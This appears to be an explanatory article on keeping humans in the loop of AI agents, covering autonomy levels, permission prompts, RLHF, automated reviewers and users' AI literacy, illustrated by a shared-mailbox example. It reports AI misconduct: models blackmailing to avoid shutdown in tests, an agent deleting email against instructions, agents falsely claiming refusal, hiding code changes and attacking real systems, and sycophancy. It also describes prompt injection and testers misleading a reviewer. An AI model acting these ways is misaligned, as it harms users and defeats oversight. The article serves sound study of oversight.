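# Keeping humans in the loop when AI is deployed, and why users' AI literacy matters alongside training

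## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop means giving a person a real chance to understand, correct or stop an automated system while it is in use. Engineers, armed forces and computer scientists have used the phrase to mean different things. Today it is mostly used about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as files, email or a web browser. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody believes it, but an agent can delete the wrong folder or send a mistaken payment itself, and its user may only find out afterwards.

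Developers try to prevent such mistakes before release with training-time methods, which shape a model's behaviour through fine-tuning or learning from human feedback. Some mistakes still get through, and much then depends on the person using the system. Researchers disagree about what would help that person most: a better-trained model with automated checks, more knowledge of AI, or working conditions that give them the time and authority to object.

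In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They point out that a system can have an overseer and still lack reliable oversight.

### Three traditions behind one phrase

In aviation and process control, the machine does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. An autopilot flies the plane, or a controller keeps a chemical plant at its set temperature, while the pilot or plant operator watches the instruments. Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this arrangement in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues restate her point, the more the machine can do, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

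In the military tradition, keeping a human in the loop means that a person authorises the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by the part a human plays. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of a remote drone can make every decision about targets, whereas the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike or when. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade, and at a review conference in Geneva in 2026 they gave themselves two more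 years.

In machine learning, people supply the material a model learns from by labelling images, correcting outputs, or comparing two answers and marking the better one. Such comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. People in this role do not step in when something goes wrong or approve decisions. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, accept that the approach works in narrow settings such as labelling, but find that it gives organisations no answer on who may overrule the system, at what stage, or on what grounds. They prefer to use "human in the loop" for a set of assigned roles, decision powers and points of intervention that covers a system's whole life.

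According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user of an agent must now both prevent accidents, as a pilot must, and authorise consequential acts, as a weapons operator must, while the developer may use the same clicks to train the next model. Pilots are paid to watch their instruments, but someone who asks an agent to book travel or tidy a disk wants the job done and takes on the watching as a side effect.

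### Training, approval and monitoring

A person can act during training, when a single decision needs approval, or while monitoring a running system. The stricter terms used in the weapons debate help distinguish these cases. A human is *in* the loop when a person must act, such as by approving the system's action, before it takes effect. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Feedback given during training fits neither definition, regardless of the amount.

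With AI agents, approval usually takes the form of a permission prompt, a message asking the user to allow a single action before the agent carries it out. Someone must decide beforehand which actions require a prompt and who receives it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives the example of a company email agent that drafts replies to customers and then pauses. Its settings require approval from the person who started the task once the email has been generated, and specify the channel for requesting it. In this example, a language model uses the agent's activity record to judge whether the point for requesting approval has been reached, so the timing of human involvement also depends on a model's judgment. The paper proposes that risky or low-confidence actions may require explicit approval, while low-risk ones run with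 less supervision.

A system can have a great deal of human involvement before use and almost none during it. Human Rights Watch described the C-RAM, a gun system that American forces deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, said that humans take part mainly in the initial programming. Operators then have about half a second to veto the machine, and few are willing to try, so on his account they are barely on the loop. Human Rights Watch sensibly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that "on the loop" amounts to "out of the loop".

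A buyer or regulator learns very little from the label "human in the loop" when it can mean either that people helped train a system or that people supervise its use. Suppose a company takes a language model that thousands of raters helped train, connects it to company files, and lets it run every night with no permission prompts and nobody reading the logs. The raters may have made harmful actions much rarer, but they judged other people's cases months earlier, and none of them can refuse what the agent is about to do tonight. A remotely operated drone can have the opposite arrangement, with no human feedback in its training, or no training at all, but a person controlling every shot.

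### Five roles for the user

An AI agent can prompt its user before every action, before some actions, or not at all. Engineers have long divided this range into levels, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suits AI agents best because it describes each level by what is left for the user to do. The paper uses the same example at every level, a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

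As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code, and it carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them.

As a *collaborator*, the user shares planning and execution with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some of the tasks, and the two work in parallel on a shared document. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over its part at any time.

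A user who acts as a *consultant* has less control. The agent plans and acts over long stretches, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over or freely edit its output.

The *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent cannot continue alone, because it has hit a failure, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential step. A consulting agent might ask what the user needs from the final report, while an approval-seeking agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it.

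The *observer* can read the activity log and halt everything with an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to change the agent's course.

An approver is thus in the loop for the actions that trigger a request and out of it, or at most on it, for all the others. An observer is on the loop at best. Feng and colleagues leave open two questions about approvers that matter a good deal for what follows: how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. (Readers of other scales should watch the labels. In the levels of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the "consultant" is the AI.)

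The paper's main claim is that autonomy, meaning the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, is a choice rather than a consequence of capability. Developers can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which for practical purposes depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A developer who worries about deletions can therefore remove the delete command, which requires nothing of the user, or keep it and require the user's approval.

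### AI literacy, domain knowledge and skill with a product

Filling one of these roles well depends partly on AI literacy, which Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They identified seventeen competencies from a review of 150 documents. A person must be able to use a computer to become AI literate but need not know how to program, since most people who deal with AI in daily life will never have to.

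The competency closest to supervision is the fifth, which involves knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well or badly and using that knowledge to decide when to rely on human skills instead. The tenth covers the human role in AI, but it reflects when it was written. It asks learners to recognise that people program systems, choose models and fine-tune them, all of which happens before the user is involved. No competency on the list covers supervising a system as it acts. To cover agents, the definition must include supervision, so AI literacy here means the knowledge and skills a person needs to use, judge and supervise AI systems.

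Domain knowledge is knowledge of the task itself, such as accounting, medicine or employment law. A bookkeeper who doesn't know how a language model works may still spot a wrong entry that a machine learning engineer might miss. Mitchell and colleagues treat robust domain knowledge as a prerequisite for stepping in when automation fails. They note that experts also rely too much on AI when the work lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language.

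Another skill is knowing how to use one particular product, such as where the stop button is, what "always allow" covers, and whether deleted items go to a bin. It is the easiest of these skills to teach in an afternoon and the quickest to go out of date, because the next version may move the button. Much of what employers call AI training probably teaches this kind of skill, so its success or failure is little evidence about AI literacy.

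### An example: the shared mailbox

Suppose a purchasing department's shared mailbox is nearly full, and an office manager tells an agent to clear it out. In a permission prompt, the agent proposes deleting a folder that nobody has opened for two years, containing 4,000 messages from a former supplier. The folder is under legal hold, which means the company's lawyers have ordered staff to keep it because it may be needed in court. The mail system does not enforce the hold, and the agent has no access to the memo that announced it.

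Domain knowledge helps the manager most in stopping the deletion, since she will refuse at once if she remembers the memo. AI literacy matters more if she does not remember it. The agent's stated reason, that the folder is old and unused, is based on what it could find in the mailbox and is no evidence that it checked for a hold. If she understands this, she has reason to ask the legal department before answering. If she knows the product, she can tell whether the messages will stay in a bin for thirty days or be permanently deleted at once, and whether "always allow" would also approve deleting the next forty folders.

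She also has to see the right information in time. A prompt that names the supplier lets her use what she knows, but if it asks her to approve the removal of "41 inactive folders", she could click yes even if she had drafted the memo herself. The prompt also has to reach somebody who can recognise the problem. Under the rule in the illustration by Cheng and colleagues, the request goes to whoever started the task, so it would reach the office manager and never the lawyers.

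Finally, she must be able to act on what she knows. She needs a way to refuse this one deletion without abandoning the whole job, the authority to leave the mailbox full while the lawyers reply, and a stop control that works wherever she is. A real case shows why the stop control matters. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who according to Fortune (2026) directs research on superintelligence alignment and safety at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw had deleted her email. TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 messages. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, and it had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. A screenshot on Willison's weblog (2026) shows her asking the agent what it was doing while it issued commands to delete mail in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.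 Treating the test inbox as evidence about the real one was arguably a lapse of AI literacy, though Yue has far more of it than most people. But once the deletions had begun, she knew what was wrong and could see it happening, and she lacked a stop control she could reach.

How much of this the office manager gets depends on the role the product gives her. As an operator, she would go through the folders herself and might notice the supplier's name. As a collaborator, she could strike the folder from the plan. As a consultant, she might be asked the useful question of whether the mailbox contains anything the company must keep. As an approver, she sees a prompt only if the settings or the agent classify the deletion as consequential. As an observer, she finds a line in the log after the folder is gone, and the off-switch can save only the folders the agent has not yet reached.

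## The view that training and automated checks should do most of the work

One answer to the office manager's problem is to rely less on her. A better-trained agent would check before deleting 4,000 messages, and a second model could block the command if the agent went ahead anyway. She would not have to understand language models or be paying attention at the right moment.

The main argument for relying on training and automated checks is scale. When a developer fixes a fault in a model, everyone who uses the next version gets the fix, including people who never read instructions. A course on AI literacy helps only those who take it, and some of them will forget what they learned. Automated checks also examine the fiftieth command of the day as carefully as the first, which few people can do.

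Developers can also repeat the process with each release. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, for example, describes tests of the company's Claude models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards did so, a change that teaching users could not have produced.

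### How RLHF works

RLHF uses people's judgements to train a model that can then score answers without those people. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) divides RLHF into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers. People then compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model. Finally, the developer trains the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 used such comparisons to train game-playing and robotic agents.

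Suppose a rater sees two replies to a request to free up space in a mailbox. Reply A lists the largest folders and asks which ones the user still needs, while reply B offers to delete everything older than two years. The rater marks A as better. From many such choices the reward model, typically a neural network, learns to give every reply a score. In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the scores predict the raters' choices through this formula:

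P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. This rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. A high score therefore predicts that raters would choose a reply over the alternatives, but the reply could still be wrong.

In the last stage, the model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result of this trade-off. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If replies A and B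 were equally likely before training and A scores one point higher, A's share rises to 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

Developers can combine several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses one for helpfulness, trained on annotators' comparisons, and another for safety, for which expert annotators looked for violations. Developers can also do without human raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review methods that take feedback from another AI model, or that reward only answers a program can verify as correct. Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback is noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next, and both methods avoid this weakness. But programs can't verify every kind of decision, such as whether a company still needs a folder.

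### Training on written principles

Training on raters' comparisons of chat replies gives a model little practice in using tools. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was chat-based RLHF without tool use. This training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not prevent misbehaviour in agent tests such as the blackmail scenarios.

Anthropic then trained the model on examples of good behaviour. Examples of the model resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests cut the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to also discuss the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A very different set of examples achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written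 account of the values and character it wants the model to have. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The approach needs this kind of transfer because no developer can list every folder that an agent should leave alone. If a model learns to act better in its own dilemmas by advising on other people's, it may also learn from general principles to be careful with a mailbox it has never seen. Anthropic's evidence for this is less direct, because its tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, whereas an agent that clears out a mailbox too eagerly is trying to help.

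### Training an agent to ask

Training can also change when an agent asks the user for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a user who asks for an operating loss carryforward, a figure from company accounts, when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. Language models often pick one reading and give a plausible answer. The paper uses rewards to teach a model when to ask, and gives credit for questions that recover what the user meant. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a checklist of points the model must settle before answering, and penalises it for answering too early.

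According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic similarly trains Claude by placing it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. On complex tasks, Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. If the training produced that difference, as Anthropic suggests, Claude now notices some of the ambiguities that users would otherwise have to catch themselves.

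Recognising when not to act is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may have to open files and query systems before it can tell that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests this ability, found that some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused.

### The automated reviewer

Some errors remain after training, so developers add a check while the agent is running. An automated reviewer is a separate model that examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Actions still need approval, but it usually comes from a model instead of a person.

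Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated reviewer in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. The reviewer puts every other action through a fast check that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about anything the check flags. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user decides what to do.

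Anthropic lets the reviewer see only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might persuasively excuse a bad action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they may contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that divert an agent from its user's request. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

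The reviewer applies a strict standard of consent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and Claude issues a command to delete branches from a shared server. The reviewer would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An email agent with the same rule would probably have refused to delete the supplier's folder in response to a general request to clear out the mailbox.

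OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is a separate agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, so the main agent may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and no network connection, and needs approval to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

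In its documentation, OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. But a user who would have been in the loop for 720 actions is now in the loop for three, and at most on the loop for the rest.

Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and the user's intentions, which supports the claim that such checks improve with each release. Anthropic made its reviewer the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The company says that in earlier tests the reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Even so, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands.

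### What training cannot settle

None of these methods can account for the legal hold, because the agent had no way to find out about it and the lawyers may have imposed it long after the developer finished training the model. A defender can reply that the agent doesn't need to know about the hold, only to ask before it permanently deletes something, and that training can teach it to ask. This is a good reply, but it returns the decision to the office manager. Anthropic accepts that an agent can fill some gaps in its plan through research, but that others concern preferences or intentions that only the user can settle.

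Her answer may also be worse than the answers the model got in training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trains a model with a simulated user who knows the true intention behind each request. In *When and What to Ask*, the simulated user supplies the missing information when the model asks for it. But the office manager may have forgotten the memo. If the agent asks whether it may delete the folder, she could say yes in good faith, and even a perfectly trained agent would then delete it.

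She also has no authority to lift the hold, because that decision belongs to the lawyers. An automated reviewer infers what the user has authorised from the user's messages, so if she types "yes, delete it", the reviewer will probably count that as consent. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe approves some risky actions for that reason. Anthropic found that in most of its own reviewer's misses, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. Anthropic now lets organisations add rules that no user's request can override, and a company could use one to protect records under legal hold. But somebody would have to know about the hold and write the rule before the agent reached the folder.

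Users also differ in what they want from an agent. In an invented example, 80% of raters prefer an agent that tidies old mail without asking, and 20% prefer one that asks first. In the formula above, an 80% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. If both behaviours were equally likely before training and β is 3, then more than 98% of the time the trained model tidies without asking, even though only 80% of raters prefer this, and it does so even for people who would rather be asked.

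In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) object to RLHF on similar grounds, because it fits a model to a population rather than to one professional. The authors, who work at a company called Pheo, propose a system that stores a professional's corrections and retrieves them to steer the agent's later work. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another language model as the judge, so it provides little evidence yet about real workplaces. Such a system could learn one person's preferences after release, but only from the errors that person notices.

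Developers also cannot train for situations they have not imagined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios like those in the test. But Anthropic found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures, such as agents that altered records or hid a change to code. In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic says these models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that usually accompany a released product.

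### What a small error rate adds up to

Even a very reliable agent makes many errors if enough people use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions and takes 40 actions in a session. About 0.4% of sessions (1 − 0.9999^40) would then contain at least one serious error. Someone who runs one session each working day would meet about one serious error a year and could reasonably think the agent safe. A company whose staff run a million sessions could not reasonably think so, because about 4,000 of those sessions would contain a serious error.

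Better training and an automated reviewer can shrink that number quickly. If training makes errors ten times rarer and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those that remain, 4,000 errors become 40. But this assumes that both methods work equally well on every kind of error. Suppose a fifth of the original errors, or 800, depend on facts that neither the agent nor the reviewer can find, such as an unrecorded legal hold. The other 3,200 errors would still fall to 32, but the total would be 832, about twenty times the earlier figure of 40. Getting the missing facts to the model would then help more than improving the model.

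The same figures count against relying on people. If users approved every action by hand, a million sessions of 40 actions would require 40 million approvals, and only about one prompt in 10,000 would involve a serious error. Few people could stay alert for that long. A defender of automated checks can fairly say that the checks should be compared with the attention people actually give, rather than with an ideal overseer's.

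### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that inattentive users could also make training worse, through a feedback loop that the developer need not intend. An alert user reads an agent's plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one accepts it because the explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts approvals from both as success, training will favour whatever people approve easily, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions, and simplified plans that a user can skim. The next version then gives users less reason to look closely, and their approvals carry even less information.

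Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they did not test it by training one agent on careful approvals and another on careless ones. Their argument also depends on developers using approvals as a reward, or at least as a measure of success. Even so, an approval does not record how carefully the user read. Weber and Taneja see the same problem in their own system, where a low rate of corrections may mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking.

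Parts of the loop are more plausible given the evidence on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. The closest real case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

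Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. The case shows that training on users' approval can contribute to worse behaviour while the usual measures look good. But these users were rating chat replies, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that fatigue distorted their ratings.

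Shapira and colleagues explain how such a bias can grow in training. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write more candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

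Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief may reward a model for answers that agree with it. This is relevant to agents because the person who set the task usually also judges the action at a permission prompt. The researchers did not test the conjecture, so it is only a second argument for the feedback loop, from a similar starting point.

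They also propose changing training by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when users only imply their views, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A similar penalty for agents would require detecting plans that are easy to approve for the wrong reasons, which is probably even harder.

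### Whether alignment will make oversight obsolete

Some people expect human oversight to become obsolete as models become better aligned, that is, more reliable at doing what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also think some failure is unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

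A more modest claim is that users can give low ratings to output that undermines oversight, and training will then remove it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident output even when it leads them to rely on AI too much. They would accept preference-based training as part of an oversight system only if someone checks users' ratings against an independent measure of how well people oversee the AI.

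A defender of this view could answer that a legal requirement for oversight does not show that the oversight works. The defender also does not need to claim that oversight will disappear. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, but say that they do not yet. Training and automated checks are worth relying on if they prevent more harm than a distracted person would, and they also leave that person with fewer decisions to think about.

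Defenders of this view can best answer the concern about the feedback loop by pointing out that developers choose what to reward. Developers can leave users' approvals out of training and use written principles, verifiable results or feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues see the shift towards AI feedback as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems. But the shift also weakens the loop they describe, since a tired user cannot distort a reward that doesn't depend on the user's approval. The drawback is that the judging model's mistakes replace those of human raters, and users can then correct the agent only while it is running.

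## The view that informed users are a safeguard of their own

Training and automated checks leave some errors for users to catch, and users who don't know what an agent can do are poorly equipped to catch them. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that existing AI literacy frameworks, which list the skills people need to deal with AI, do not prepare users for this task. The definition by Long and Magerko, which he says every major framework since has built on, fits someone who asks an AI system a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent's user is closer to what lawyers call a principal, a person who authorises somebody else to act for them. The office manager has authorised the agent to delete mail, and she may learn what it did only from its own report.

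### The assumptions that agents break

Nama finds three assumptions in the older frameworks. The first is that users can see an output and judge it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read it, but the user of an agent that clears out a mailbox never sees most of the searches it runs, the messages it opens or the commands it issues. The second is that users have time to reconsider, because bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it. An agent can transfer money, send messages or delete records in milliseconds, and recognizing the mistake afterwards won't undo it. The third is that the user acts and the AI system only informs. When an agent acts instead, responsibility spreads across several parties, and it may be unclear which of them controlled the decision that did the harm.

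How badly these assumptions fail depends on the product. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, they still hold for an operator, who approves every step, but hardly hold for an observer. A mail system that keeps deleted messages for thirty days gives users back some time to reconsider. Nama agrees that design matters and calls default settings "literacy interventions whether or not they are intended as such", because they influence whether users ever learn to supervise an agent.

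Nama's claim that existing AI literacy has no vocabulary for this relationship is less convincing. He points to three frameworks and questionnaires, among them UNESCO's framework for students, and says that none includes delegation, oversight or accountability for what an agent does. But Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Framework* makes delegation one of its four competencies, and describes an "agency" mode in which people set up AI to perform future tasks independently. Nama is still partly right, because Anthropic uses "delegation" to mean setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI, while he uses it to mean understanding how much authority one is handing over. The office manager could choose a sensible job for the agent and still give it access to far more mail than the job needs.

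### Six competencies at work in the mailbox

Nama lists six competencies that an agent's user needs. He gives each a single line and leaves the details to a companion paper, *From Evaluator to Principal*, but the shared mailbox example gives a fair idea of what the office manager would need to be able to do.

Delegation, in his sense, happens before the agent opens any messages. When she connects it to the mailbox, she would notice that permission to "manage" mail includes deleting it permanently and covers her colleagues' correspondence as well as her own. She could then let the agent read mail and propose actions but not delete anything, if the product offers that choice.

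Oversight means monitoring an agent and limiting what it does. An informed user might first let it remove only newsletters, check what it removed, and stop it if it moves on to letters from suppliers. If it reports that a folder is unused, she would ask what it checked.

She also needs to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, which Nama calls accountability attribution. Several people contributed to the loss of the supplier's folder: the manager who approved the deletion, the lawyers who announced the legal hold only in a memo, whoever connected the agent to the mailbox, and the developer who built it. A manager who has thought about this beforehand has a good reason to send doubtful cases to the legal department.

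Attack surface awareness means knowing that outsiders can manipulate an agent through what it reads. Anyone can write to a purchasing department, so any incoming message could contain a prompt injection. A manager who understood this would be reluctant to let one agent both read new mail and forward or delete messages without approval.

Agent-specific informed consent, Nama's term for knowing when an agent rather than a human is acting, matters more to the people around the user. If the agent writes to the former supplier to ask whether the old correspondence still matters, the supplier should know that no employee wrote the question. The user's colleagues should also know when the agent deletes something through her account, since the deletion will look like her own work.

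Consent is a harder problem than this definition suggests. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed the risks of agents, and argue that asking for consent once, at the start, works badly for agents. An agent told to book a restaurant may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a table, and try another that the user would have preferred. By then the first restaurant already has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a task, other agents working on it may carry on. Asking for consent at every step would probably fail as well, because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading.

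The last competency is calibrated trust, which means trusting an agent neither too much nor too little. Summer Yue trusted her agent too much because it had worked well on a test inbox, which was a poor guide to how it would handle her real one. An office manager who rereads all 4,000 messages before each deletion trusts the agent too little, and it saves her no work.

Much of this work takes place before the agent acts. This strengthens Nama's argument, because people can make good decisions about access and scope when they are not rushed, even if they are poor at spotting a harmful command among forty harmless ones.

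### How the deficit grows

Nama borrows the word "debt" from software engineering, where programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. He argues that organisations add to the literacy debt whenever they deploy agents without preparing people to supervise them, and that this debt then compounds in three ways.

He calls one of them normalisation. Each time people grant a permission without understanding it, they become more willing to grant the next. Agents typically keep permissions between sessions and users rarely revoke them, so an agent's access tends to widen. If an office manager allows deletions for a clear-out in March, the agent may still have that permission in October, when somebody asks it to file invoices.

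The debt also grows because new agents interact with older ones. Suppose the finance department installs an agent that settles disputed invoices by searching old correspondence. It can't use messages that the mailbox agent has deleted, and neither agent's user sees both the deletion and its effect on the dispute.

Nama's last mechanism is institutional path dependence. An organisation that skips training for one agent has no teachers or materials ready for the next, and catching up becomes more expensive each time. By his account, public education is slow to help because a national curriculum takes five to seven years to update, while agents change within months. He therefore wants some of the teaching built into products, such as short lessons that appear when a risk arises or simulated agents to practise on.

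The mechanisms are plausible, but Nama's paper contains no primary data to test them, and he describes his evidence from healthcare, fraud and unequal internet access as illustrative. The $12.5 billion in fraud losses he cites from the US Federal Trade Commission covers all fraud, whether or not agents were involved, and the medical studies he cites concern systems that give advice. Users may also learn from their mistakes, which would reduce some of the debt, and he has no evidence about which effect is larger. His point about slow curricula applies mainly to skill with particular products. Knowing that a stranger's email can redirect an agent will probably remain useful through several versions of the software.

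### Literacy that fits the job

Nama writes about users in general, while Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, focus on knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. They interviewed 28 of them in five professional groups about what responsible work with AI requires. The researchers object that a narrow focus on efficiency leaves out the people whom a mistake could hurt. For example, a diagnostic system trained on unrepresentative data may misdiagnose patients from some ethnic groups more often, and a doctor who has learned only to work faster with the system has no reason to check for this.

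Passlack and colleagues treat AI literacy as a toolbox from which each job needs different tools. It includes technical knowledge, ethical awareness and personal dispositions such as self-motivation. They also introduce role-ability fit, a match between a role's responsibilities and a person's capacity to carry them out and answer for them. The office manager's fit is poor because her role requires her to approve deletions, including those of records under a legal hold she may never have heard of.

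A company can improve the fit by teaching her more, which is Nama's remedy, or by changing her role so that the legal department approves any deletion of old correspondence. The second remedy is probably more reliable here because it doesn't depend on her memory. Passlack and colleagues conclude that developers, organisations and users must share responsibility. Otherwise, literacy training could become a way to blame users for decisions they were never equipped to make. The interviews are good evidence of what workers think they need, but they cannot show that better-informed workers prevent more harm.

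### Teaching supervision and testing for it

Some software engineering teachers have turned supervision into exercises. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) equates agentic literacy with "supervision literacy". After an agent changes a program, students should be able to explain the intended change, justify the permissions they gave, inspect what the agent altered, interpret the test results, identify side effects and describe how they would recover. The paper's principle is that an agent's work should come with more independently checkable evidence. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) would give students' agents more autonomy in stages, as the students show that they can supervise them.

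An office manager would find much of this hard to copy. Programmers can usually compare the old and new versions of a file line by line and restore the old one, but a mailbox may offer only a trash folder. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends training for everyone who delegates to agents or oversees them, and accordingly pairs it with careful interface design and policies that limit delegation in sensitive tasks.

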